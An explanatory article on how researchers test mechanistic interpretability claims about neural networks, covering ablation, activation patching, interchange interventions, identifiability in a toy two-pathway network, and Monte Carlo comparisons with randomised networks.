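# Testing explanations of neural network behaviour against rival computational hypotheses

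## What an explanation of a network claims and how it can be tested

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs are good. Nobody writes the steps by which a trained network reaches an answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover those steps by examining the network's internals. It produces explanations, which are simpler descriptions of a network's computation, meant to answer questions about the network. One explanation could be that a certain pattern in a language model's internal state makes it refuse harmful requests. Another could be that a few dozen components supply the right name at the end of a sentence.

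Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that in one sense researchers already know every low-level cause inside a network, because they can write down all its weights and functions. Such a list gives no understanding, so people look for a short algorithm in familiar terms. That algorithm may be a "just-so" story that matches the network's outputs but has nothing to do with its internals. To guard against this, a researcher can compare the explanation with alternatives that might have produced the same findings, such as a network that never learned the task or a different algorithm with the same outputs.

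### What researchers offer as explanations

A neural network computes many intermediate values, called activations, as it processes an input. In an image classifier, one activation might rise when the picture contains a tree and stay near zero otherwise. Early work looked for individual units that responded in this way. But networks often spread a piece of information over many units, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this led researchers to try to explain things other than single units.

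A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations to predict a property of the input. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, imagine a probe that reads layer 12 of a language model and tells positive from negative text with 92% accuracy. This result would show that a classifier can extract sentiment from layer 12, but not that the network uses sentiment there. The same problem arises in neuroscience. Hu and colleagues cite work on human vision in which the category of a seen object could be read from signals across much of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised the object.

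A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a combination of a few patterns from a long dictionary. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many patterns at once. Each pattern is called a feature, and researchers label it by looking at the texts that activate it. They might label a feature "honesty" if it responds to sincere statements. Joshi and colleagues caution that many different dictionaries can do about equally well on the training objective, so the features found are not the only possible ones. They also caution that the label depends on the comparison texts. If the honest examples happen to be formal too, "formality" fits the feature equally well.

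A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim produces a behaviour. One much-studied circuit, in OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 small, is a group of attention heads, which are components that move information between word positions. When a sentence about giving stops just before the recipient's name, these heads supply the name.

An algorithmic explanation names variables and steps, for example "add the first two numbers, then add the third". To describe the inside of the network and not only its outputs, it needs an alignment map, a function that specifies which part of the activations stands for which variable.

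### Interventions on a four-node network

A structural causal model consists of variables, equations for computing each variable from others, and outside inputs that follow some probability distribution. A network fits this definition with almost no reinterpretation. Its activations are the variables, its functions are the equations, and its wiring shows which variables depend on which. The outside inputs come from the input distribution, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats as part of what is to be explained, so arithmetic prompts define a different behaviour from factual questions. Once a researcher has fixed this distribution, a question such as "what would the outputs look like if this activation were always 5?" has one answer.

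Researchers can test an explanation of a neural network by precisely measuring and changing its variables. Geiger and colleagues contrast networks with weather, brains and economies, where nobody can do this for every small variable.

A simple example is a network with four nodes. The input X is a list of three random digits (a, b, c). Two hidden nodes compute H1 = a + b and H2 = c, and the output is Y = H1 + H2. On the input (2, 3, 4), the activations are H1 = 5 and H2 = 4, and the output is 9. An intervention changes an internal value during a run, and the rest of the computation then uses the changed value.

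Ablation is an intervention that removes a component's contribution. Setting H1 to zero on this input changes the output from 9 to 4. Many researchers instead replace the component's value with its average. The average of H1 over all inputs is 9, which gives an output of 13. The two ablations move the output in opposite directions, so a result is hard to interpret without knowing which kind was used. Ablation is also the usual way to test a circuit. The researcher ablates everything outside it and measures the circuit's faithfulness, meaning how closely what remains reproduces the full network's behaviour.

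Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. On the input (5, 1, 8), H1 is 6. Copying that 6 into the run on (2, 3, 4) makes the output 6 + 4 = 10. In larger networks, one node feeds many others. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) defines a version that patches a single connection, so that only one downstream node receives the copied value.

With language models, the two inputs are usually a clean prompt and a corrupted one that changes the answer. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, according to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), while copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether the clean ones are necessary for it. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for a simplified model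 that how well patching a component restores an answer does not limit how much ablating it hurts performance, or vice versa. Sufficiency and necessity can differ because of redundancy. If several components carry the same information, any one of them may restore the answer, and the network can still do without any one of them.

An interchange intervention patches the network, makes the corresponding swap in a proposed algorithm, and compares the outputs. Suppose the algorithm computes S = a + b and returns S + c, with H1 standing for S. If S is given its value from the input (5, 1, 8), the algorithm returns 6 + 4 = 10, the same as the patched network. A rival algorithm computes T = b + c and returns a + T, with H1 standing for T. The two algorithms agree on all ordinary inputs, but under the swap T takes the value 9, so the second algorithm predicts 2 + 9 = 11 where the network gives 10.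 An intervention for which rival explanations predict different outputs, as they do here, is called a discriminating intervention.

Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that at 100% the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network, and below that an approximate one. The theory does not specify which swaps to include, as *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes, and the choice can decide the outcome. The wrong algorithm in the example scores about 7%, all by coincidence, if both inputs are random, but 100% if the experimenter swaps only between inputs that differ in b alone.

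### Association, intervention, counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels, each needing stronger evidence than the one below. Joshi and colleagues apply these levels to refusal, in which a language model declines a harmful request.

At the level of association, the researcher only observes. She collects prompts, notes which ones the model refuses, and checks whether the activations h at some layer help to predict the outcome y, that is, whether p(y | h) differs from p(y). If they do, she can say that refusal is decodable from this layer, but not yet that the layer computes refusal, or even that the model represents refusal there. An earlier layer could hold some other concept that influences both these activations and the refusal.

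At the level of intervention, she replaces the activations with chosen values and lets the run continue. She then compares p(y | do(h := h′)), where "do" marks a value that the experimenter has imposed, with the ordinary refusal rate. If they differ, she can conclude that intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions. She cannot conclude that she has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold up against new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals.

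Hu and colleagues add a caution about ablation, based on zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one song region of a finch's brain immediately disrupts its singing because the loss upsets downstream circuits, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. A related effect occurs in language models, where later components can partly compensate for an ablated attention head. The size of an ablation's effect therefore depends on the rest of the system as well as the missing part, and does not by itself show what operation that part performed.

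A counterfactual question is about one particular run of a model. For example, if a jailbreak prompt has produced a harmful answer, we can ask what change to the activations would have made the model refuse that same prompt. The answer supports a claim only about that run.

Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactuals as mostly out of reach for current methods. Pearl's recipe is to infer the outside factors behind the observed run, change the variable, and recompute with those factors held fixed. In their view, ordinary patching only changes the variable. This seems too strict for questions about activations. The outside factors of a run are the prompt and, if the model picks its words at random, the random seed, and a researcher can hold both fixed and run the network again. Counterfactuals about concepts, such as "had the model recognised the request as harmful", are harder because they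 depend on knowing which activations represent the concept.

Published claims are often worded more strongly than their evidence supports. Joshi and colleagues had language models classify 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, and about half could be read as claiming more than the method supported. The classification relied on verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which many researchers use loosely, so the figure is better evidence of how papers word their claims than of whether their findings are false.

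### Estimates, uncertainty and identifiability

A single run of a network is exact, but nobody can run it on every possible input, so these tests also need statistics. The estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to measure. For refusal, it could be the share of a stated population of harmful prompts that the model refuses after a stated change to its activations. The estimator is the procedure that approximates it, such as drawing 1,000 of those prompts, making the change and counting the refusals. Much confusion comes from measuring one estimand and reporting another, for example when a study measures a probe's accuracy but reports it as a finding about what the network uses.

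A 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimate, computed by a procedure that captures the true value in at least 95% of repetitions of the study. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses a standard bound that works for any score between 0 and 1, with no further assumptions about how the scores vary. With n independent runs, the interval extends √(ln(2/0.05)/(2n)) on either side of the estimate. That is 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 prompts, and narrowing it to one point takes about 18,400 prompts. The guarantee holds only if the researcher fixes n beforehand. A researcher who decides when to stop by looking at the results as they arrive needs a wider kind of interval, which the paper also provides.

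A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if a null hypothesis, often that nothing of interest is going on, were true. A small p-value counts against the null hypothesis, but it is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

None of this helps when the evidence cannot separate two explanations even in principle. Suppose a researcher sees only the inputs and outputs of the four-node network. "Add a and b first" and "add b and c first" predict the same output on all 1,000 possible inputs, so testing every input would not favour either one. The two form an equivalence class, a set of explanations that the available evidence cannot distinguish. A task is identifiable if its questions single out one best explanation, up to symmetries accepted in advance, such as renaming the variables. More data of the same kind would not shrink an equivalence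 class, although it does narrow confidence intervals. In this example, a few well-chosen swaps at H1 would distinguish the two explanations.

### The dead salmon

The best-known warning about careless testing in this field comes from brain imaging. In June 2009, Bennett, Baird and colleagues presented *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* at the Human Brain Mapping conference (Stanford Law School, *What a dead salmon reminds us about fMRI analysis*, 2009). They reported putting a dead salmon in a scanner, showing it photographs of people in social situations, and asking it which emotion the person in each picture was feeling. They then ran a common analysis, which tests each small cube of the image, or voxel, for a change in signal between photographs and rest. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed the threshold of p < 0.001, several of them in a cluster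 inside the brain cavity.

The error was failing to account for the number of tests. At that threshold, about one test in a thousand comes out positive by chance, so 8,064 tests should yield roughly eight false positives. Neighbouring voxels also share noise, which makes false positives clump together into something that looks like a brain region. Some standard corrections for multiple comparisons limit the probability of getting any false positives across all the tests, and others limit the expected share of false positives among the findings. Bennett and colleagues applied both kinds, and no active voxels remained, even at a lenient setting of 0.25. Every major software package already included these corrections. In the later journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues found that 193 of 260 relevant articles in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 had used them, but only 9 of 42 posters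 at one conference session had.

Interpretability researchers adopted the comparison because their methods also search thousands of activations for a pattern, and because several have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses "dead salmon" only for cases in which a complete analysis produces an explanation of a system known to contain no relevant mechanism.

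The analogy is limited because the fish's signals were noise, which correcting for the number of tests removed. A network with random weights still passes on information about its input, so a probe on it can reliably beat chance by a wide margin. Correcting for the number of tests won't remove that result, but comparing the trained network with randomised ones can show how little of it depends on training.

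### Null models and rival explanations

A null model is a network or set of components that a researcher builds to lack the claimed mechanism and then analyses in the same way as the original. It might be a randomised network or, for a circuit, a random set of components of the same size. If the null model scores as well as the original, the score is not evidence for the claimed mechanism.

A rival explanation is a specific competing account of the computation that makes its own predictions. An explanation can beat a null model without ruling out its rivals. In the earlier example, where the experimenter swapped only between inputs that differed in b, both addition algorithms scored 100% on the trained network, and both would score far lower on a copy with scrambled weights. Comparing the two networks would correctly show that the trained one had learned something about addition, but it would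 give no reason to prefer the true algorithm to the false one.

In a classical statistical test, the "alternative hypothesis" is usually the one the researcher hopes to support, and the null hypothesis is the one she tries to reject. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to test their findings against alternative computational hypotheses, which are stated accounts of how the same finding could arise from a different computation, or without any learned computation. Despite its name, an alternative computational hypothesis often serves as the null hypothesis in such a test. For example, the researcher supposes that random weights would do just as well, and asks how surprising the trained network's score would then be. The null hypothesis can also be a rival explanation, such as "some other circuit of this size is at least as faithful". If the test fails to reject that hypothesis,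 the rival may still be false, but the experiment has not ruled it out.

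## A toy network with two sufficient pathways

Even a network with one input and two internal nodes can contain three different circuits that score perfectly on the usual test. This example comes from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo, Portet and Peyrard, December 2025, since revised). It illustrates a general framework in which an explanation is a model that a researcher fits to a network, much as a statistician fits a line to data points.

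The input X is either 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output Y is 1 if at least one of them is 1 (Y = A or B). On every ordinary input, A and B agree, so Y = X.

Ablating A by setting it to zero does not change the output, because B still carries the input through. Ablating only B does not change it either. A researcher who removed one component at a time would conclude that neither matters. But ablating B leaves only A, so the same result shows that A alone reproduces the network's output exactly.

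Philosophers call this overdetermination, meaning that an effect has several causes, each sufficient on its own. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses the textbook example of two people who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would still break if only one of them threw, so removing one rock at a time reveals no cause.

Automated methods have the same problem. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) tested three circuit-search algorithms on an OR gate with inputs from two attention heads. One of them, ACDC, removed whichever input it examined first and kept the other, so its answer depended on the search order. A second algorithm found only one input and added several unnecessary nodes, and the third found neither input.

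### Queries, admissible explanations and an error measure

A query is any well-defined question about the network on a stated distribution of inputs, such as "what would the output be if A were always 1?" *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defines an interpretability task by three choices:

- a query distribution μ, which lists the questions an explanation must answer and gives each a weight;
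- a class ℰ of admissible explanations, such as all circuits or all linear probes;
- an error measure D, which compares the explanation's answer with the network's.

Write N for the network together with its input distribution, q(N) for the true answer to a query q, and Sₑ(q) for the answer that explanation e gives. The risk of e is its average error over the queries:

L(e) = 𝔼[ D( q(N), Sₑ(q) ) ], with q drawn from μ.

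The best explanation is the member of ℰ with the lowest risk, and its risk is the residual risk. If the residual risk is high, no explanation in ℰ answers the queries well, and the researcher needs a different class. A task is identifiable when only one explanation has the lowest risk, up to accepted symmetries.

For a large network, researchers estimate L(e) by sampling some queries, running the network on some inputs for each, and averaging the error. They then pick the explanation with the lowest average error. The toy network is small enough that L(e) can be computed exactly.

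### Three circuits with no error

The admissible explanations are the four circuits that the internal nodes can form: {A, B}, {A}, {B} and the empty circuit ∅. A circuit's answer to a query is the output of the network when every node outside the circuit is set to zero. Let X be 0 or 1 with equal probability. The error on a query is the total variation distance between the output distributions of the circuit and the network, averaged over X. Each output in this example is 0 or 1 with certainty, so the error is the probability that the circuit and the network disagree.

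Ordinary faithfulness uses a single query, the output given X with no intervention. Circuit {A} sets B to zero and computes Y = A OR 0 = X, which is correct. Circuit {B} is correct for the same reason, and {A, B} leaves the network unchanged. The empty circuit always outputs 0, which is wrong whenever X = 1, so its error is 0.5. The task is not identifiable because three circuits share the minimum risk of zero.

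A common response is to prefer the smallest faithful circuit. This eliminates {A, B} but leaves {A} and {B} tied. Swapping the names A and B leaves the network unchanged, so any preference that treats the two nodes alike must rank the two circuits equally. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) makes a similar point about larger circuits, where the smallest faithful version needs only one of the connections into each OR gate. Ten independent two-input OR gates would give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally small, equally faithful circuits.

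An honest report of such a case would give the whole equivalence class of explanations, stating that either pathway is sufficient and that the data fit both. Researchers seldom do this. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes that researchers routinely write about "the circuit" for a task, and it found no papers that stated identifiability as an assumption.

### Five queries and one remaining circuit

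Four more queries cover the output when the experimenter sets A to 0, A to 1, B to 0 or B to 1. If a circuit contains the node, the intervention sets it to that value. A circuit that lacks the node has already fixed it at zero, so the intervention does not change its output. Each of the five queries has weight 1/5.

| Query | Network's output | Error of {A, B} | Error of {A} | Error of {B} | Error of ∅ |
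|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | X | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A set to 0 | X | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B set to 0 | X | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| **Risk (average)** | | **0** | **0.2** | **0.2** | **0.7** |

Circuit {A} is wrong under two interventions. Setting A to 0 makes the circuit output 0, but in the real network B still passes X along, so the two disagree when X = 1. Setting B to 1 makes the real network output 1, but the circuit still outputs X, so they disagree when X = 0. The circuit's risk is (0 + 0.5 + 0 + 0 + 0.5)/5 = 0.2. Circuit {B} makes the same errors with A and B swapped. The empty circuit's risk is (0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 + 1)/5 = 0.7. Only {A, B} has no error, so the new task is identifiable.

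These interventions are ordinary. Setting A to 1 gives it the value it has when X = 1, as activation patching from a run on that input would.

### Why more queries can only remove exact explanations

An explanation is exact if it answers every query on the list correctly. Adding a query can remove explanations from the exact set but can't add any, because an exact explanation must still answer all the old queries correctly. Deleting queries can only enlarge the set or leave it unchanged. As long as the weights on the queries are positive, they affect how badly the inexact explanations score, but not which explanations are exact.

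The rule does not extend to explanations that are merely the best available. Suppose the researcher admits only {A} and {B}, and tests them on the output with no intervention and the output with A set to 1. Circuit {A} predicts both correctly, so it is the best explanation. If she adds the query with B set to 1, {A} is wrong on that query half the time, {B} is wrong on the query about A half the time, and they tie with a risk of 1/6. Adding the query therefore reduces the number of exact explanations from one to zero but increases the number of best explanations from one to two.

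Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, prove that if some configurations never occur in ordinary data, no amount of such data can guarantee correct predictions about interventions that create them. This generalises the earlier point about collecting more data of the same kind. They propose running an intervention on the real system for which the candidate models predict different results, discarding the candidates it contradicts, and repeating until no permitted intervention can distinguish the remaining ones.

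On the toy network, this takes two interventions. With X = 0, setting A to 1 produces an output of 1, which eliminates {B}. Setting B to 1 instead eliminates {A}. No single intervention can eliminate both, because the output of an OR gate always equals one of its inputs, and the circuit containing that input would predict the output correctly.

Khanzadeh and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers trained on 60,000 pictures of three coloured digits. Ink colour tracked the size of the digit, so a network could succeed by using either colour or shape. The networks made no errors on new pictures of the same kind, but when the researchers edited a single digit, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based answer 26% of the time. The method needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image to determine how each network would respond to the permitted edits.

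Its guarantee holds only if the true account is among the candidates at the start. If the toy network had a third connection that carried X straight to the output, so that Y = A or B or X, circuit {A, B} would still answer all five queries correctly. The mistake would appear only if someone set A and B to zero together while X = 1, because the network would then output 1 and the circuit 0. Khanzadeh and colleagues met this problem in their experiments when a network bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on. Guarantees about interventions on that unit could then be false without any warning. Twenty further interventions chosen at random exposed 69% of the false guarantees, so a few random checks are a useful but incomplete precaution.

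The toy example is also easy because anyone can see which interventions will separate the pathways. In a large network, a pathway may be redundant on some inputs and essential on others. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats finding the right interventions in such networks as an open problem.

### Probe accuracy, faithfulness and IIA as special cases

Researchers already make the three choices whenever they report a standard score, though they rarely write them down.

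| Score | Queries | Admissible explanations | Error measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | The value of a property, given the activations, with no intervention | Linear classifiers | Classification error |
| Circuit faithfulness | The output when everything outside the circuit is ablated | Subgraphs of the network | Difference between output distributions |
| Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) | All interchange interventions, equally weighted | Alignments between an algorithm and parts of the network | 0 if the outputs agree, 1 if not |

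For IIA the match is exact, since IIA = 1 − L(e).

A probe recovers X from node A with 100% accuracy, and circuit {A} is perfectly faithful, but the IIA for A is 75%. This IIA is measured against the algorithm "store X in a variable S, then output S", with A standing for S. The patched network's output matches the algorithm's for three of the four combinations of base input and source input. When the base input is 1 and the source input is 0, the algorithm outputs 0, but B keeps the network's output at 1. Letting B stand for S also gives 75%.

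If A and B together stand for S, the swap changes both and the IIA is 100%. The algorithm "make two copies of X and combine them with OR" also reaches 100%, with one copy at each node. These two explanations are compatible because the first is a coarser description of the same network. Using a coarser description is therefore another way to deal with redundancy, but it leaves out the fact that there are two pathways.

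### Four ways for an explanation to fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four problems that researchers often lump together as fragility.

Estimation error comes from limited or badly analysed data. Someone who tests the toy network on five random inputs has a 1 in 32 chance of drawing only zeros, in which case the empty circuit looks perfect. Larger samples and corrections for multiple comparisons reduce this error.

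Misspecification means that even the best admissible explanation is poor. If the researcher admits only circuits with at most one node, her residual risk on the five queries is 0.2, however much data she collects. The paper suggests treating the debate over whether networks store concepts as straight-line directions as a question about misspecification, by measuring the residual risk of the class of linear features.

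Non-identifiability is the problem with {A} and {B} under ordinary faithfulness, where more precise estimates would only confirm the tie.

The remaining failure is to estimate one quantity and make a claim about another, as when a researcher reports a probe's accuracy as evidence of what the network uses. Activation patching can mislead in the same way. The effect of patching one component is well defined, but it does not show that the mechanism is located in that component.

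Comparing the trained network with randomised copies can expose many mismatches of this kind, but it would not choose between {A} and {B}.

Non-identifiability has two sources. One is underspecification, where the data don't determine a single description. It mainly affects probes, sparse autoencoders and other methods that predict without intervening. Suppose a linear probe predicts X from A and B as w₁A + w₂B. Since A and B always equal X, any two weights that add up to 1 predict X exactly. The usual remedy is to restrict the class of explanations. For example, requiring the smallest sum of squared weights leaves only w₁ = w₂ = ½.

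Overdetermination is a property of the network itself, which contains more than one sufficient pathway. It mainly affects ablation and circuit discovery. Restricting the class is a poor remedy, because a rule that admitted only {A} would produce a unique answer by hiding the other pathway. Richer queries work better, as the five-query task showed.

It is uncertain how often large language models are overdetermined in this strict sense. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it. Researchers had already found compensation by later components, but Mueller classes this as preemption, a related kind of redundancy. Where several components act at once, their effects often add up, so removing any one of them makes a measurable difference. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points to a study of the language model Llama-2 7B that found several interchangeable pathways that write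 the answer at the same time. This is closer to the toy network, but establishing strict overdetermination would still require showing that each pathway is sufficient when the others are inactive.

### The search for the one true algorithm

A realist holds that a trained network implements one particular algorithm, and that researchers should try to find that algorithm whatever they plan to use it for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend a view of this kind in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They use the term "ur-explanation" for the ideal account of a network's behaviour in terms of its learned internal structure. Their goal is explanatory faithfulness, which requires an explanation's intermediate steps to match the network's activations at each layer. Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the explanation give the same outputs as the network.

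*A Mathematical Philosophy* bases its claim that there is something to match on an argument from the philosophy of science that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if they were not at least roughly true. The full version applies this argument twice. First, networks predict new data so well that their internal structure must roughly reflect real structure in the world. Second, if an explanation predicts a network's activations layer by layer, and those activations pass causal tests for being representations, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the explanation were far from the ur-explanation.

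The toy network shows how much the realist's criteria depend on causal tests. The explanation "A copies X, and Y copies A" predicts both A and Y perfectly on every ordinary input, and no miracle is needed to account for that success. One causal test requires that removing the information from the activations make the network worse at its task. Each node fails this test on its own, but the pair passes. The realist's criteria therefore lead to the right answer only if someone thinks to ablate both nodes together. The argument also supports the existence of an ur-explanation better than its uniqueness, since a network's success does not show that only one description captures its structure.

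*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that realists can keep their view, but anyone who wants the true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out, which is what identifiability means. This seems right, since the toy network has two pathways and a realist who relied on ordinary faithfulness would have missed that fact.

### The appeal to simplicity

When several explanations fit, scientists often choose the simplest. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that simplicity is one of several virtues that make an explanation more likely to be true. They give an example from sparse autoencoders, whose designers usually measure simplicity by how few features are active at once. Measuring it by description length in bits instead reduced unwanted feature splitting and made the resulting explanation unique.

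That example also shows that the choice of measure matters. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the number of entities in an explanation, its description length, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. They acknowledge that these measures can rank explanations differently, and that the right one for interpretability is still an open question. For example, minimising the sum of squared weights in the linear probe on A and B gives equal weights, while minimising the number of non-zero weights gives a probe that uses A alone or B alone.

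A preference for small circuits does no harm after the five queries, because only {A, B} is left, but applying it earlier discards {A, B}, the only circuit that would have survived them.

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, turn the preference into a rule by choosing the explanation with the shortest description among those that meet a fixed standard of faithfulness. Their standard applies to each part of the network, so an explanation must reproduce the OR gate as well as the final output. But the researcher chooses the inputs on which to compare the explanation with the network. In ordinary runs the gate receives only two zeros or two ones, and on those inputs "copy A" and an AND gate both reproduce its output perfectly. Distinguishing them from an OR gate requires inputs where A and B differ, which arise only under intervention,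 so the simplicity rule still depends on the researcher including those inputs.

### Descriptive statistics and the choice of task

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, argue that an explanation is a statistic of a function, because it reduces a complicated function to a few numbers, as a mean or median does for a set of data. The important question is what we can learn from those numbers. Bordt and colleagues complain that researchers often publish new methods without saying which question the output can be used to answer, and that users then misread it, for example by taking a score of zero to mean that a feature is irrelevant. The same misreading is possible in the toy network, where ablating A has zero effect even though A is half of the mechanism.

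*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this view for queries that only observe, but adds that many claims in interpretability are about interventions. The toy network and a network containing only A both compute Y = X, so no statistic of their input-output function can tell them apart. The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, though, because Bordt and colleagues also allow statistics that depend on a network's parameters. The output after setting A to 1 is also a number computed from the network, and it can be used to answer a specific question.

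Researchers who can choose the question can choose one that favours the explanation they like. For example, they could use three queries: no intervention, A set to 1, and B set to 0. Circuits {A} and {A, B} answer all three correctly, while {B} has a risk of 1/3. If the researchers prefer small circuits, they will then select {A} and can report a unique explanation with no error.

Some freedom is unavoidable. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, someone who wants to steer a model roughly can accept a cruder explanation than someone who needs a guarantee about its behaviour. Once the three choices are fixed, however, there is a fact about which explanation has the lowest risk. People using the framework can still choose a convenient task, but they should state it, so that a reader can see that nobody set B to 1.

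## Probes and sparse features compared with randomised networks

The first rival hypothesis to test is that the finding needs no learned mechanism, because a probe can beat chance even on a network with random weights. Stating the task clearly does not rule this out.

An early check of this kind tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's decision. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues showed that these maps can still look plausible after someone randomises the classifier's weights, a result that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites as one of several warnings. A map that stays much the same after the classifier loses everything it learned can't reveal much about what it learned. Researchers found the same problem with probes in 2018 and 2019, when they recovered linguistic information from randomised word representations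 with surprisingly high accuracy.

### A Monte Carlo test

The test compares one number from the trained network with the same number from many null networks:

1. Choose a statistic, such as a probe's accuracy on sentences it has not seen.
2. Build B null networks, for example by drawing new random weights for the same architecture B times.
3. Rerun the whole method on each null network and record the statistic.
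4. Count the null results that are at least as large as the trained network's result, and compute p = (1 + count)/(B + 1).

In the third step, the researcher trains a new probe on each null network and chooses its settings the same way she did for the trained network. If she tried ten settings on the trained network and kept the best, she must try the same ten on each null network and keep the best, or the comparison will favour the trained network.

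| Null results at least as large as the observed one | p for B = 20 | p for B = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/21 ≈ 0.048 | 1/101 ≈ 0.0099 |
| 1 | 2/21 ≈ 0.095 | 2/101 ≈ 0.020 |
| 4 | 5/21 ≈ 0.24 | 5/101 ≈ 0.0495 |
| 5 | 6/21 ≈ 0.29 | 6/101 ≈ 0.059 |

If the trained network were another draw from the null family, its score would be equally likely to land at any rank among the B + 1 scores, so with B = 20 it would outscore every null network by chance one time in 21. The extra 1 in the formula counts the trained network among the draws. Without it, a researcher whose 20 null networks all scored lower would report p = 0, which 20 draws cannot justify.

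The false-positive rate at the 0.05 level stays at or below 0.05 for any number B of randomised networks. A larger B gives finer p-values and makes a real difference easier to detect. With B = 20, the result is not significant if even one randomised network does as well as the trained network, while with B = 100 it is still significant if up to four do.

Testing several layers raises the problem of multiple comparisons. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/12 ≈ 0.0042 for the twelve layers of the language model BERT. Even if the trained network outscores all B = 100 null networks, the result misses that threshold, which requires at least 239 null networks. An alternative that needs fewer null networks is to compare the best layer's score in the trained network with the best layer's score in each null network.

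### Sentiment, parts of speech and places

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three probing tasks with B = 100. Each experiment uses 10-fold cross-validation, which trains a probe on nine tenths of the data, tests it on the remaining tenth, and repeats this until every tenth has been used for testing.

The first task was to classify 1,000 sentences from IMDb film reviews as positive or negative. For each layer of BERT, the researchers averaged the activations over each sentence and trained a linear probe on the result. Their null networks were copies of BERT with new random weights. At every layer, the probe on the trained network did much better than chance but not significantly better than the probes on the random copies.

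A random copy of BERT still gives each word its own consistent vector. The average of those vectors over a sentence works roughly like a word count, so a probe can use it to detect words such as "awful" and "wonderful". The probe's accuracy on these sentences is therefore not evidence that the trained network represents sentiment in a richer way. It may well do so, and its advantage over the random copies did grow in the later layers.

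The second task was to label each word with its part of speech, using 500 sentences from a standard dataset, CoNLL-2003. The researchers again compared BERT with fully randomised copies. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, as in earlier work, and only those layers did significantly better than the randomised copies. Even their advantage over the copies was much smaller than their advantage over always guessing the most common label. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it comes from the word itself ("table" is usually a noun) and is preserved by random layers, so the useful measure is how much the trained network adds.

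The third task tested whether a language model has something like a map of the world. The researchers used Pythia-160m, a 160-million-parameter model from the open Pythia family. They averaged its activations over each place name and trained a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude from the averages. The null networks kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent words and word pieces at the input, but had random weights in their transformer blocks, the repeated units that process the text.

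R² is the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe accounts for. It was already about 0.45 on the raw embeddings, before the first block. With random blocks, it fell gradually to about 0.38 at the last layer. The trained blocks did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the gap was large compared with the spread of the null results, with a standardised effect size of about 25.

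The test does not quite establish the paper's conclusion that the model learns to encode space beyond what its embeddings contain. A block that passed the embeddings along unchanged would keep R² at 0.45 and easily exceed the null of 0.38. To show that the blocks add spatial information, the trained layers would have to score above 0.45. The effect size of 25 is also a poor measure of how big the improvement is, because the 100 null networks score so similarly that even a small gap produces a large value.

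### What each null leaves in place

The embeddings in the third experiment were learned in training, so a null that keeps them cannot show whether the network as a whole learned anything about geography. A different null could show this, and the table lists the main options.

| Null | What it preserves | What a higher score on the real data and network suggests |
|---|---|---|
| New random weights throughout | Architecture and inputs | Training contributed to the finding |
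| Random blocks, trained embeddings | Learned word vectors as well | The trained blocks add or preserve something that random ones lose |
| One block randomised | All other trained weights | That block's weights matter to the finding |
| Activations at one layer randomly rotated | Distances and angles between activations | The finding depends on particular units, not just on overall geometry |
| Labels shuffled | The whole trained network | The activations really do predict the labels |
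| Partly trained checkpoint | Early learning | Later training contributed |

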